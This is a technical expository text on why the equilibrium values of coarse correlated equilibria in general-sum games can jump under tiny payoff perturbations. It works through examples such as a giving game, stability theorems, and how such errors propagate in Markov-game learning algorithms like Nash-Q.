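With the cost (c = 0.01), the condition c·p₁ ≤ 0 implies p₁ = 0, and the same holds for player 2. The only CCE is therefore the one in which nobody gives and both players get 0. With the bonus (c = −0.01), the condition c·(1 − p₁) ≥ 0 implies p₁ = 1, and again the same holds for player 2, so in the only CCE both players always give and both get 1.01.

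The payoffs differ by 0.02 and the values by 1.01, about 50 times as much. If the cost and the bonus are 0.0001 instead, the payoffs differ by 0.0002 and the values by 1.0001, about 5,000 times as much. When the cost and the bonus are both c, the ratio is (1 + c)/(2c), which grows without limit as c shrinks, so no Lipschitz constant works. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the ratio. Weaker bounds, such as a multiple of √δ for a payoff difference of δ, fail too, because the difference in values stays above 1 however small δ becomes.

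Each player here has only one alternative to the strictly dominated action, so that action gets probability zero, unlike in the four-action game of Boone and Mertikopoulos. A player who commits to the alternative gains whenever the plan recommends the dominated action.

### No selection rule can help

When a game has many CCEs, a jump in the value may just mean that the solver has switched from one to another. Xie and colleagues account for this by defining the value through a rule that selects one CCE, such as the one with the highest total payoff or the one with the highest entropy (the most random). In the giving game, the choice of rule makes no difference because each table has only one CCE. The value also jumps under the stricter concepts of Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium. Every equilibrium of either kind is a CCE, so each table's only CCE is also its only Nash equilibrium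 and its only correlated equilibrium.

The two tables lie on either side of the game with c = 0, where giving is free. Both conditions then hold with equality whatever the players do, so every joint distribution is a CCE and the possible equilibrium values fill a square, from 0 to 1 for each player. A selection rule has to pick one point in this square, and no point is close to both (0, 0) and (1, 1). The rule that maximises the total payoff picks (1, 1), which fits the games with a small bonus but drops by 1 as soon as giving carries any penalty. A rule that picked (1/2, 1/2) would jump by 1/2 on both sides, and every rule jumps by at least 1/2 on at least one side. The full set of CCEs is better behaved, since the plans on both sides are still CCEs at c = 0, but an algorithm that requires a single value cannot use the full set.

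### Players who are almost indifferent

In the formula p₂ − c·p₁, player 1's own choice changes player 1's payoff by only 0.01, while player 2's choice changes it by 1. Changing the payoffs by 0.02 is enough to reverse player 2's preference. Player 2 then gains almost nothing by switching, but player 1 gains or loses a full unit. The same is true with the players' roles swapped.

The size of the jump therefore depends on how much each player's action affects the other's payoff, and hardly at all on the size of the payoff change. If giving added 100 to the other player's payoff instead of 1, the same 0.02 change would move each value by 100.01.

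With only one player, a tiny payoff change cannot move the value this much. Suppose the player picks the action a with the highest payoff u(a), and a perturbation changes each payoff by at most δ, to u′(a). The original best action a* still has a payoff of at least u(a*) − δ, so the maximum falls by at most δ. Swapping u and u′ shows that it also rises by at most δ. The best action can still change. If two actions have payoffs of 1 and 1.01, and the 1.01 falls to 0.99, the player switches actions, but the value only moves from 1.01 to 1. A nearly indifferent player loses very little by switching, and there are no other players for the switch to affect.

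Two-player zero-sum games have the same protection. Their value v is the largest expected payoff that the row player can guarantee with a mixed strategy. An expected payoff is an average of table entries, so a strategy that guarantees v in the old table still gets at least v − δ in the new one against any reply. The new value is therefore at least v − δ, and the same argument with the tables swapped shows that it is at most v + δ. Lipton (2009), in *Brouwer’s Fixed Point Theorem is Unstable*, gives a linear programming version of this proof.

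The bound applies to CCEs because every CCE of a two-player zero-sum game has the value v. By the minimax theorem, the row player has some action that gets at least v against the column player's part of the plan, so following the plan must give the row player an expected payoff of at least v. By the same reasoning, the column player's expected payoff must be at least −v. The two payoffs add to zero, so the row player's is exactly v.

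This still works if the perturbation makes the game slightly general-sum. Suppose each player's payoff table is within δ of its zero-sum original. In any CCE, the row player expects at least v − δ, the column player expects at least −v − δ, and their payoffs sum to at most 2δ, so the row player's payoff lies between v − δ and v + 3δ. One player's gain is roughly the other's loss, and each player has a guarantee that limits that loss. The giving game has no such limit, because the players' total payoff can be anything from about 0 to about 2.

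Lipton points out that the optimal value of a linear program is not stable in general, since a slight change in the constraints can leave it with no solution. The program for a zero-sum game is stable because the guaranteed payoff is one of the unknowns, and lowering it by δ is enough to satisfy every constraint that the perturbation broke. The program for an exact CCE has no such unknown. Its constraints compare two payoffs of the same player, and in the giving game, changing the sign of c rules out the only plan that was allowed.

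### A stable gap and an unstable value

Although the equilibrium value jumps, each game's CCE is still nearly an equilibrium of the other game:

| Plan | Game in which they play it | Payoff from following | Payoff from best commitment | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | Cost of 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 (keep) | 0.01 |
| Both keep | Bonus of 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 (give) | 0.01 |

In any matrix game, a CCE remains an approximate CCE after a small payoff change. Suppose σ is a CCE of one game, and no payoff in a second game differs by more than δ. In the second game, a player's expected payoff from following σ is at most δ lower, and the expected payoff from committing to any fixed action instead is at most δ higher. No player can therefore gain more than 2δ by deviating, so σ is a 2δ-approximate CCE of the second game. For the two tables of the giving game, this bound is 0.04 and the actual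 gain is 0.01. The same reasoning shows that the equilibrium gap of any fixed plan changes by at most 2δ.

Suppose an algorithm estimates that giving raises the giver's payoff by 0.01, when it actually lowers it by 0.01. It outputs a plan in which both players give and predicts a payoff of 1.01 each. The players get 0.99, so the prediction is off by 0.02, and neither could gain more than 0.01 by leaving the plan. But the equilibrium value of the true game is 0, so as an estimate of that value, the prediction is off by 1.01.

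Here the mistake helps the players. In the opposite case, the algorithm mistakes a bonus for a penalty and recommends that both players keep. Each gets 0 instead of 1.01, yet neither can gain more than 0.01 by deviating alone. A small equilibrium gap limits how much a player can gain by deviating alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the players do about as well as they would in an exact equilibrium.

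When giving costs 0.01, a player who gives with probability p gains exactly 0.01·p by committing to keep. This gain is at most 0.01, so every joint distribution is a 0.01-approximate CCE, including the one in which both players always give. In a 0.001-approximate CCE, each player gives at most a tenth of the time, and neither can expect more than 0.1. The accuracy needed to estimate the equilibrium value closely depends on the cost of giving, which may not be available to the algorithm.

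The instability is harmless if the goal is only to find a plan that nobody has much reason to leave. It matters when a proof requires the estimated equilibrium value to be close to the true one, or requires close payoff tables to have close values. Xie and colleagues faced the second requirement in their proof, so they changed their algorithm to let the proof rely on the plan's small gap instead.

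### Earlier examples

Xie and colleagues credit the example to a question on MathOverflow, a Q&A site for mathematicians, about how a perturbation affects the equilibrium value of a general-sum game. Researchers had noticed the underlying problem well before that.

In 1998 Hu and Wellman proposed a learning rule for general-sum Markov games that updates the Q-values using the Nash equilibrium value of the next stage game. Their convergence proof needed every update to be a contraction, which means that it shrinks the distance to the correct Q-values by at least the discount factor γ. Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a counterexample. For a perturbation of size 0.01, it amounts to these two tables:

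| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0.98, 1.01 |
| **B** | 1.01, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 |

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.01, 1.01 | 0.99, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.98 |

B is dominant in the first table and A in the second, so the equilibrium value rises from 0.99 to 1.01 for each player. The value changes by twice as much as the payoffs, so if γ is above 1/2, the update increases the distance instead of shrinking it. The failure is much milder than in the giving game because the other player's choice affects a player's payoff by only 0.02. A factor of 2 was still enough to invalidate the proof. Bowling remarked that small changes in Q-values can in general change the equilibrium value a lot.

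Lipton, working with Vangelis Markakis and Aranyak Mehta, traced the problem to fixed-point theorems, which mathematicians use to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. If the graph of a function only touches the diagonal at some point without crossing it, a slight shift can make that fixed point disappear. Mehta found a family of two-by-two games in which the equilibrium payoffs jump. One member of it looks like this:

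| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0.005, 1 |

Top is dominant for the row player, and the column player's best reply is Left, so the players get 1.01 and 0.01. If the row player's two payoffs in the top row are lowered to 0.99 and 0, Bottom becomes dominant, the column player moves to Right, and the players get 0.005 and 1. Each equilibrium is the only CCE of its game. The column player's payoff table is the same in both games. The row player is nearly indifferent, so a small payoff change is enough to move them to Bottom. This gives the column player a strong reason to move to Right, which lowers the row player's payoff by 1.005 overall.

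How different can the equilibrium payoffs of two nearby games be? Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2010), in *Equilibrium payoffs of finite games*, proved that there is no limit. Given any two games with the same number of players, they construct two others that are as close together as one likes, where one has the same Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs as the first original and the other has the same as the second. The simplest case of their construction joins two outcomes, (x, y) and (x′, y′), with all four numbers positive:

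| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | x′, y′ | x − b, 0 |
| **Bottom** | x′ + b, 0 | x, y |

Bottom gives the row player b more than Top, whatever the column player does. If b is slightly above zero, the row player chooses Bottom, the column player replies with Right, and the outcome is (x, y). If b is slightly below zero, the row player chooses Top, the column player replies with Left, and the outcome is (x′, y′). In each case, this is also the only CCE, for the same reason as in the giving game. For larger games, the proof of Lehrer and colleagues deletes strictly dominated actions one after another. That proof does not directly apply to CCEs, because a CCE can give such actions positive probability.

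### Is this only a problem for near-ties?

All these examples depend on a player who is almost indifferent, which may be too special a case to worry about. When keeping yields 0.01 more than giving, whatever the other player does, a perturbation of size δ can reduce this margin by at most 2δ. As long as δ is below 0.005, keeping stays dominant, the game keeps its only CCE, and the value moves by at most δ.

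Viossat proved in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* (2009) that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, then so does every game close enough to it. With three or more players, this fails for Nash equilibria. How close the games must be depends on the game, and in the giving game this distance shrinks to zero along with the cost. In *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (2017), Balcan and Braverman assume stability. They study two-player games whose Nash equilibria do not move far when the payoffs change a little, and show that approximate equilibria of these games are easier to compute than the best general result suggests.

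So the objection is right about most individual games, since exact ties are rare when payoffs are drawn at random. It is less convincing for learning algorithms, because the margins are usually unknown in advance. Payoff estimates accurate to 0.01 cannot distinguish a penalty of 0.005 from a bonus of 0.005. An algorithm's designer also wants a guarantee for every table the data might produce, including those with near-ties. Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, still name the instability of CCEs as an obstacle and use the Find-CCE subroutine of Xie and colleagues to get around it.

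## Which features of the equilibrium set change continuously

We can picture a joint distribution as a point in space. With four cells, as in the giving game, the possible distributions fill a tetrahedron, and each corner puts all the probability on one cell. Each CCE inequality,

Σ σ(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

is linear in σ, so it slices the tetrahedron along a plane and keeps one side. The CCEs are what remains after all the slices. They form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners.

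The coefficients in square brackets are differences between two payoffs, so a perturbation of size δ changes each of them by at most 2δ. Small changes in the coefficients tilt the planes that bound the polytope, which usually changes the polytope only a little. The worst case is an inequality whose coefficients are all zero. It excludes no points, but an arbitrarily small perturbation can make it exclude some. When giving is free, every inequality of the giving game is like this, and the CCEs fill the whole tetrahedron. Any cost of giving, however small, shrinks the set to the corner where nobody gives, and any bonus shrinks it to the corner where both players give.

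### Equilibria can vanish, but not appear out of nowhere

Suppose that a sequence of games converges to a game G, that σₖ is a CCE of the k-th game, and that these CCEs converge to a joint distribution σ. Then σ is a CCE of G. Because σₖ is a CCE, it satisfies a set of inequalities, in each of which a finite sum of probabilities times payoff differences is at least zero. As k grows, each sum converges to the corresponding sum for σ and G, which is therefore also at least zero.

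This property, called upper hemicontinuity, implies that every CCE of a game close enough to G lies close to some CCE of G. Otherwise, some sequence of games converging to G would have CCEs that all stay at least a fixed distance from every CCE of G. The joint distributions form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of these CCEs would converge, and its limit would be a CCE of G, which is a contradiction. *Perturbation theory for games in normal form and stochastic games* (Tijs and Vrieze, 1977) proves the same property for Nash equilibria of general-sum games. In a related result for games with infinitely many actions, *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2008) shows that approximate correlated equilibria can converge only to exact ones as the permitted gain from disobeying shrinks to zero.

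If all CCEs of G have the same payoffs, then the equilibrium value is continuous at G under every selection rule, because any CCE selected in a nearby game is close to a CCE of G. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition even when they have many CCEs. The value can jump only at a game whose CCEs have different payoffs, such as the giving game with c = 0.

The reverse property, lower hemicontinuity, would mean that every CCE of G has a close neighbour among the CCEs of each nearby game. The giving game shows that this fails, since any positive cost removes all but one of the CCEs at c = 0. A game in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* has a milder version of the same problem, where x is close to zero:

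| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | −1, −1 | x, x | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Equilibrium payoffs change continuously at x = 0, although the set of CCEs does not. At x = 0, no cell pays either player more than 0, and each player can secure 0 by committing to C. In a CCE, both players must therefore get exactly 0 every time, which happens only in the three diagonal cells, so the CCEs form a triangle with those cells as its corners. If x is slightly below 0, (B, B) no longer pays enough to be part of a CCE, and the triangle shrinks to the side joining the other two cells. Both players' equilibrium payoffs are still 0, and if x is slightly above 0, they lie between 0 and x.

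### Approximate equilibria carry over

An η-approximate CCE of a game is an (η + 2δ)-approximate CCE of every game within δ of it, so an exact CCE is 2δ-approximate in those games. Tijs and Vrieze showed the same for Nash equilibria. The 2δ cannot be reduced. If a player is indifferent between two actions, and the perturbation lowers the payoff of the recommended action by δ and raises the other's by δ, the player gains exactly 2δ by switching.

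However, a 2δ-approximate CCE need not be an exact CCE of any game within δ of the original. In the giving game with a cost of 0.01, the plan in which each player gives a tenth of the time is a 0.001-approximate CCE. But keeping remains strictly dominant in every game within 0.0005 of this one, so the plan is not an exact CCE of any of them.

A fixed plan's equilibrium gap and payoffs are both Lipschitz in the game's payoffs. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) points out that any algorithm that estimates all payoffs to within a common error can learn Lipschitz properties. The best or worst total payoff among a game's equilibria has no such guarantee, because small payoff changes can add or remove equilibria.

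### What slack buys

Much of the problem disappears for an algorithm that accepts η-approximate CCEs with a fixed η > 0. Take two games within δ of each other and an η-approximate CCE σ of the first. In the second game, σ may leave a gain of up to η + 2δ, which is slightly too much. To repair it, let the players follow an exact CCE τ of the second game with probability 2δ/(η + 2δ), and σ otherwise. The gain from committing to an action is then the weighted average of the gains under the two plans, so it is at most

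(η + 2δ) · η/(η + 2δ) + 0 · 2δ/(η + 2δ) = η.

The repaired plan is an η-approximate CCE of the second game and departs from σ with probability below 2δ/η. For fixed η, the set of η-approximate CCEs therefore changes continuously in both directions.

The repair works because players can randomise over plans. Tijs and Vrieze give an example without randomisation where it fails. In essence, a player picks a number between −1 and 1 and earns nothing if the number is negative and η times the number otherwise. Every choice is within η of the best. If the payoff factor rises even slightly above η while the tolerance stays at η, none of the negative numbers is close enough to the best any more.

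Suppose the algorithm picks the η-approximate CCE with the highest expected value of a fixed objective, which assigns a number to each cell. Let W be the difference between the largest and smallest numbers. The repair lowers the objective by at most W · 2δ/η, so the best achievable value is Lipschitz with constant 2W/η. If the objective is the total payoff of n players, it also changes with the table, which adds n to the constant.

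The same bound follows because the optimum of a linear program is a concave function of the slack in the constraints, so each further unit of slack raises the optimum by no more than the one before. The optimum can rise by at most W as the slack grows from 0 to η, so beyond η it rises by at most W/η per unit, but there is no such limit at zero slack.

In the giving game, an η-approximate CCE allows each player to give with probability up to η/c when giving costs c (or always, if c is below η). For η = 0.001, the highest total payoffs are:

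| Cost of giving | Exact CCE | 0.001-approximate CCE |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 1.998 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.998 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.398 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.198 |

The total no longer jumps, but just above c = 0.001 it falls about 2,000 times as fast as the cost rises. Lowering every payoff from giving by δ and raising every payoff from keeping by δ increases the cost by 2δ, so the total can change by about 4,000δ. This is close to the general bound, since W is about 2 here. A smaller η brings the plan closer to an exact equilibrium but makes the total fall faster.

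Slack in the equilibrium constraints prevents jumps in the optimal value of the objective, but not in every player's payoff. Suppose each player can keep or give, where giving provides the other player with 1, and the rule selects the 0.001-approximate CCE that is best for player 1. If giving costs 0.0001, player 2 always gives and player 1 always keeps, for payoffs of −0.0001 and 1 respectively. If giving instead earns a bonus of 0.0001, both players give and each gets 1.0001. Player 1's payoff barely changes, but player 2's rises by more than 1. Backward induction in a Markov game uses every player's value, so such jumps can still affect it. Adding an entropy or risk term to the objective can remove them by making the optimal plan unique.

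Some games have slack of their own, meaning that some plan is strictly better for each player than any commitment. In Chicken, the plan that gives probability 1/3 to each cell except the crash beats every commitment by at least 1/3. After a perturbation of size δ, a player may gain up to 2δ by making a commitment instead of following a CCE of the original game, and mixing in the equal-thirds plan with probability 6δ removes that gain. The same method turns a CCE of the perturbed game into one of the original, so near Chicken even the set of exact CCEs changes continuously. The total payoff ranges from 0 to 12 across the cells, so its highest equilibrium value moves by at most 72δ, plus 2δ for the change in the payoffs themselves. A plan that is stable in this way isn't necessarily sensible, since the plan of strictly dominated actions in the game of Boone and Mertikopoulos has a slack of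 1/6 and so also survives small perturbations.

### Games with only one equilibrium

A plan that always recommends the same action to a player has no slack, because committing to that action leaves the player's payoff unchanged. A game whose only equilibrium is such a plan can still be stable. By Viossat's theorem, the games with only one correlated equilibrium form an open set, so a game in this set still has only one after a small enough change in payoffs. The new equilibrium uses the same actions as the old one, possibly with slightly different probabilities.

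The main step of the proof shows that a unique correlated equilibrium is a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that every action a player never uses gives a strictly lower payoff than the ones they do use. By upper hemicontinuity, Nash equilibria of nearby games lie close to the original one, so the used actions keep positive probability and the unused ones remain strictly worse. Each nearby game therefore has a correlated equilibrium at which exactly the same inequalities hold with equality as in the original game.

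This equilibrium is also the only one. The whole polytope of a nearby game lies close to the old equilibrium, so any inequality that was strict at the old equilibrium is strict throughout the new polytope. If the new polytope contained more than one point, it would have another corner, where some further inequality would hold with equality. But all the remaining inequalities are strict, so no such corner exists.

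For Nash equilibria, the theorem holds with two players but fails with three. Viossat gives a counterexample from Eilon Solan in which three players sit in a circle and each chooses 1 or 2. Each player earns 1 for choosing differently from the player before them and 0 for choosing the same, except that everybody earns 1 if all choose 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for all to choose 1. If the third player's payoff for being the only one to choose 2 is lowered from 1 to 0.99, there are also Nash equilibria in which the first player chooses 2 with any probability up to about 0.0099 and the others choose 1.

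In the original game, the first player earned 1 from either action when the others chose 1, so the equilibrium was not quasi-strict. The first player could not sometimes choose 2 in equilibrium, but only because the third player would then switch to 2 as well. The lower payoff removes the third player's incentive to switch. The original game has several correlated equilibria, so the theorem for correlated equilibria does not apply to it. For example, a mediator can choose one of the three players at random to play 2 while the other two play 1.

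### Does the theorem extend to CCEs?

For pure equilibria, it does. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, proved that a combination of actions a* is the only CCE of a game exactly when there are positive weights γᵢ such that, for every other combination a,

Σ γᵢ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ)] < 0,

where the sum runs over the players. If the condition holds, any plan that sometimes departs from a* makes the average of this sum negative, so at least one player gains by committing to their part of a*. A table has finitely many cells, so all the strict inequalities survive a sufficiently small perturbation. The condition doesn't require dominant actions. It holds, for example, in two-player contests where players spend effort to win shares of a fixed prize, as long as the contest has a strict pure Nash equilibrium.

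A unique CCE can also be mixed, but only when two players randomise over two actions each, as in matching pennies. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that a unique CCE is always quasi-strict, so Viossat's argument also works for the CCE polytope. At a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium, the CCE inequalities hold with equality exactly for the actions in use, and nearby games have an equilibrium that uses the same actions. The games with a unique CCE therefore form an open set too.

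Fewer games have a unique CCE than a unique correlated equilibrium. Almost every two-player zero-sum game has a unique correlated equilibrium, but many of them have several CCEs. In rock-paper-scissors, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to randomise evenly and independently, but a mediator who draws each of the three ties with probability 1/3 produces another CCE.

### Locally stable, but with no common constant

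An open set of stable games is compatible with the proof that no Lipschitz constant exists, because the size of the safe neighbourhood depends on the game. In the giving game, it shrinks to zero along with the cost. Similarly, a step function is flat on both sides of the step but has no Lipschitz constant across it.

Even within the safe neighbourhood, the value can change quickly if the equilibrium is mixed:

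| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1.01 | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |

The column player slightly prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom, and the row player wants to avoid both outcomes. In the only CCE, both randomise evenly, and the column player expects 0.505. If each of the column player's payoffs changes by 0.001, to 1.009 and 1.001 in the top row and −0.001 and 0.011 in the bottom row, the row player must choose Top with probability 0.6 to keep the column player indifferent. The column player's expected payoff then rises to 0.605, a change 100 times as large as the perturbation. The same perturbation would change the payoff even more if the column player's preference between Left and Right were weaker.

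### Every shape of payoff set can collapse

Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2018), in *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games*, showed how much can disappear at once. For any polytope of payoff lists, however large, they construct a game whose correlated equilibrium payoffs fill exactly that polytope. In the two-player version, the same argument works for CCEs. For the line segment between (1, 3) and (3, 1), their game is:

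| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The CCEs are all the mixtures of (A, A) and (B, B). Each player does at least as well by committing to B as by following a plan, so a CCE can use only cells where neither player would have done better with B. If the row player's payoff at (B, A) rises to 1.01 and the column player's at (A, B) rises to 3.01, B becomes strictly dominant for both, and the only equilibrium payoffs left are (3, 1). A similar change also removes all but one equilibrium when the polytope is larger.

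These games are rare, and Lehrer and colleagues call them highly non-generic. But a small change in the opposite direction makes the equilibria robust. If the two payoffs fall to 0.99 and 2.99 instead, (A, A) and (B, B) both become strict equilibria, and all their mixtures are still CCEs. Lehrer and colleagues use this idea to prove that, for any given polytope, there are open sets of games whose correlated equilibrium payoffs come arbitrarily close to it. A wide range of equilibrium values can therefore persist under every small perturbation, so it does not indicate a near-tie. A learning algorithm still needs a selection rule in these games.

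### Assuming that equilibria are stable

Balcan and Braverman define stability for two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1. A game is stable with parameters δ and Δ if every Nash equilibrium of every game within δ of it lies within distance Δ of some Nash equilibrium of the original game. The distance between two equilibria is the largest share of probability that either player has to move between actions to get from one to the other. This condition is a quantitative form of upper hemicontinuity.

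They also prove an equivalent condition: every well-supported 2δ-approximate equilibrium lies within Δ of an exact one. "Well-supported" means that players use only actions whose payoff is within 2δ of the best. When giving lowers a player's payoff by 0.01, this excludes giving a tenth of the time. The player would gain little overall by abandoning that plan, but it uses an action that is clearly worse.

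With m actions per player and accuracy η, the best general method for finding approximate Nash equilibria searches through strategies that use about (log m)/η² actions each. In a game with parameters η/2 and Δ that doesn't have too many Nash equilibria, fewer actions are enough. Their number shrinks to about Δ² log(1 + 1/Δ) times the general figure, or about 1/40 of it for Δ = 0.1, ignoring constants. The method also works with only a perturbed payoff table, and it finds strategies within Δ of an exact equilibrium of the true game. Δ doesn't have to be known in advance, because the method can try larger and larger sets of actions until it succeeds.

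A weak stability assumption doesn't make it easier to find equilibria, however. Balcan and Braverman prove that even if all η-approximate equilibria lie within 8η^(1/4) of a single exact one, finding an η-approximate equilibrium is as hard as finding an (8η)^(1/4)-approximate equilibrium of an arbitrary game. For η = 10⁻⁸, all the approximate equilibria can lie within 0.08 of the exact one, and finding one is still as hard as solving an arbitrary game to an accuracy of about 0.017.

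The definition also measures changes in plans rather than in values. Balcan and Braverman give a zero-sum example in which the row player's payoffs are 1 and 0.99 in the top row and 0.99 and 0.98 in the bottom row. Swapping the 1 and the 0.98 makes both players switch to their other action, so the plan moves as far as possible, but the value stays at 0.99. The definition therefore classifies the game as very unstable, although its value is Lipschitz in the payoffs.

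A game can also be stable in this sense while its equilibrium value jumps, which is a more serious problem for anyone who needs a continuous value. Stability limits where new equilibria can appear, but it allows old ones to disappear. When giving does not affect the giver's own payoff, every pair of strategies in the giving game is a Nash equilibrium, so any equilibrium of a nearby game was already an equilibrium before the change. The game is therefore perfectly stable, with Δ = 0 for every δ, but its equilibrium value still jumps when payoffs change slightly.

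## How a payoff error travels through the steps of a Markov game

In a Markov game, the payoff table at each step contains the equilibrium values of the next step. If a tiny error in the rewards makes the value of one state jump, every earlier stage game that can lead to that state gets a large payoff error.

### A reversed choice

Suppose that only player 1 has a choice at step one. Stopping ends the game and pays each player 0.5. Entering pays nothing immediately and leads to the giving game at step two. Backward induction solves the giving game first and uses its value as the payoff for entering:

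| Cost of giving | Player 1's payoff from stopping | Player 1's payoff from entering | Choice | Value of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.5 | 1.01 | Enter | 1.01, 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | Stop | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two games have the same rewards at step one, and their rewards at step two differ by at most 0.02. Yet at step one, player 1 prefers entering by 0.51 in the first game and stopping by 0.5 in the second.

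The option to stop limits player 1's loss to 0.51 but does not limit player 2's loss. If player 2's payoff when player 1 stops were −100, the same change in the cost would lower player 2's value from 1.01 to −100.

Transition probabilities can shrink an error as it passes back to earlier steps. If an action leads to the giving game with probability 0.1, a jump of 1.01 in that game's value changes the action's Q-value by 0.101. A near-tie at an earlier step can then magnify the error again. Suppose step one is itself a giving game, in which giving raises the other player's payoff by 10 and lowers the giver's own by 0.05. Each player who gives also raises the probability of reaching the small giving game by 0.1, and otherwise play ends. If the small game is worth 1.01 to each player, giving at step one raises the giver's own payoff by 0.101 − 0.05 = 0.051, so both players give and each expects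 10.152. If the small game is worth 0, giving lowers the giver's payoff by 0.05, so both keep and get 0. A change of 0.02 in the last rewards therefore changes each player's value for the whole game by more than 10.

### Errors only add up for a fixed plan

Backward induction solves every stage game again after the rewards change. If the players keep the same plan instead, the total error is the sum of the errors at each step.

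Take two games with the same states, actions and transitions, whose rewards differ by at most δ at each of H steps. A joint policy π produces every sequence of states and actions with the same probability in both games, and the total reward along a sequence differs by at most Hδ. So each player's expected total differs by at most Hδ too. The same is true if player i leaves the plan for a policy πᵢ′ while the others follow π₋ᵢ, since this is just another fixed way of playing. Write Vᵢ for player i's value at the start of the first game and Wᵢ for the value in the second. If π is a CCE of the first game, then

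Wᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) + Hδ ≤ Vᵢ(π) + Hδ ≤ Wᵢ(π) + 2Hδ.

A CCE of one game is therefore a 2Hδ-approximate CCE of the other. The bound is tight, because the indifferent player who can gain 2δ in a matrix game can gain that much at every step. In a 100-step game, rewards accurate to within 0.0005 keep the gap at or below 0.1.

In the game with the option to stop, an algorithm that mistakes the penalty for a bonus recommends entering and giving, and again nobody can gain more than 0.01. If it mistakes the bonus for a penalty, it recommends stopping, and keeping if the players ever reach step two. A player 1 who entered and gave would then get 0.01 instead of 0.5, so nobody gains by deviating and the plan is an exact CCE of the true game. It still pays each player 0.5, where backward induction on the true game would have found a plan worth 1.01. (That induction would never return the mistaken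 plan, because keeping is not an equilibrium of the second stage game.)

Errors in the transition probabilities cost more. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and joint action the probability of any set of next states differs by at most ρ between the two games. We can then run the games side by side so that at each step they separate with probability at most ρ. If they separate after step h, the rewards still to come differ by at most H − h in total. Adding this up over all steps, the value of a fixed policy moves by at most ρH(H − 1)/2, so together with the reward errors the equilibrium gap is at most

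2Hδ + ρH(H − 1).

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. To keep the gap within 0.1 over 100 steps, ρ must be about 0.00001, even if the rewards are exact. In a discounted game, the corresponding bound is 2δ/(1 − γ) + 2γρ/(1 − γ)².

*Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) contains a theorem of this kind for Nash equilibria in Markov policies, with several ways to measure the distance between transition distributions. One version of its bound is tighter but uses the true transition probabilities. The other needs only the sizes of the modelling errors, so it is more practical when the true game is unknown.

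These bounds protect a finished plan, but not an algorithm that feeds estimated equilibrium values into further estimates.

### When repeated updates converge

Value iteration is the standard algorithm for discounted games. It starts with a guess of every player's value in every state and repeats the backward-induction step, using the equilibrium values of the stage games as the next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D. The resulting Q-values differ by at most γD, because the discount factor γ multiplies everything after the current step. If solving a stage game never magnifies payoff differences, the next guesses also differ by at most γD. After t rounds the difference is at most γᵗD, so all starting guesses converge to the same values. With γ = 3/4, 17 rounds reduce a difference of 1 to less than 0.01.

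In 1996 Michael Littman and Csaba Szepesvári turned this argument into a general convergence condition. The operation that converts a table of Q-values into a value must be a non-expansion, meaning Lipschitz with constant 1. The maximum, used in single-player problems, and the minimax value, used in two-player zero-sum games, both qualify. Bowling and Veloso (2000) point out in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that Shapley's original algorithm for zero-sum games is value iteration with the maximum replaced by the value of the stage game. Littman's minimax-Q learns the same values from observed play. It converges if the opponent keeps trying every action, even if the opponent never settles on an equilibrium.

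General-sum equilibrium values do not qualify. With a cost of 0.01, the giving game magnifies payoff differences about 50 times, so discounting could compensate only if γ were below about 0.02. For any positive γ, some smaller cost defeats it. (Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, do obtain a contraction under further conditions, by changing the equilibrium concept.)

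When all players have the same payoffs, the proof works if the solver always picks the best joint action, because the solver is then taking a maximum. But such games can also have worse equilibria with different values, and *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) notes that value iteration may then lose its contraction property.

### Nash-Q

Q-learning estimates Q-values from experience. After each move, it shifts the estimate for that move part of the way towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Nash-Q, the learning rule behind Bowling's counterexample, computes that value from a Nash equilibrium of the next state's stage game, so each learner has to maintain Q-values for all players.

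Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that Nash-Q converges under restrictions on the stage games that arise during learning. Either all of these games must have a global optimum, where every player gets their highest possible payoff, or all must have a saddle point, a Nash equilibrium in which no player would be worse off if the others deviated. The updates must use these global optima or saddle points.

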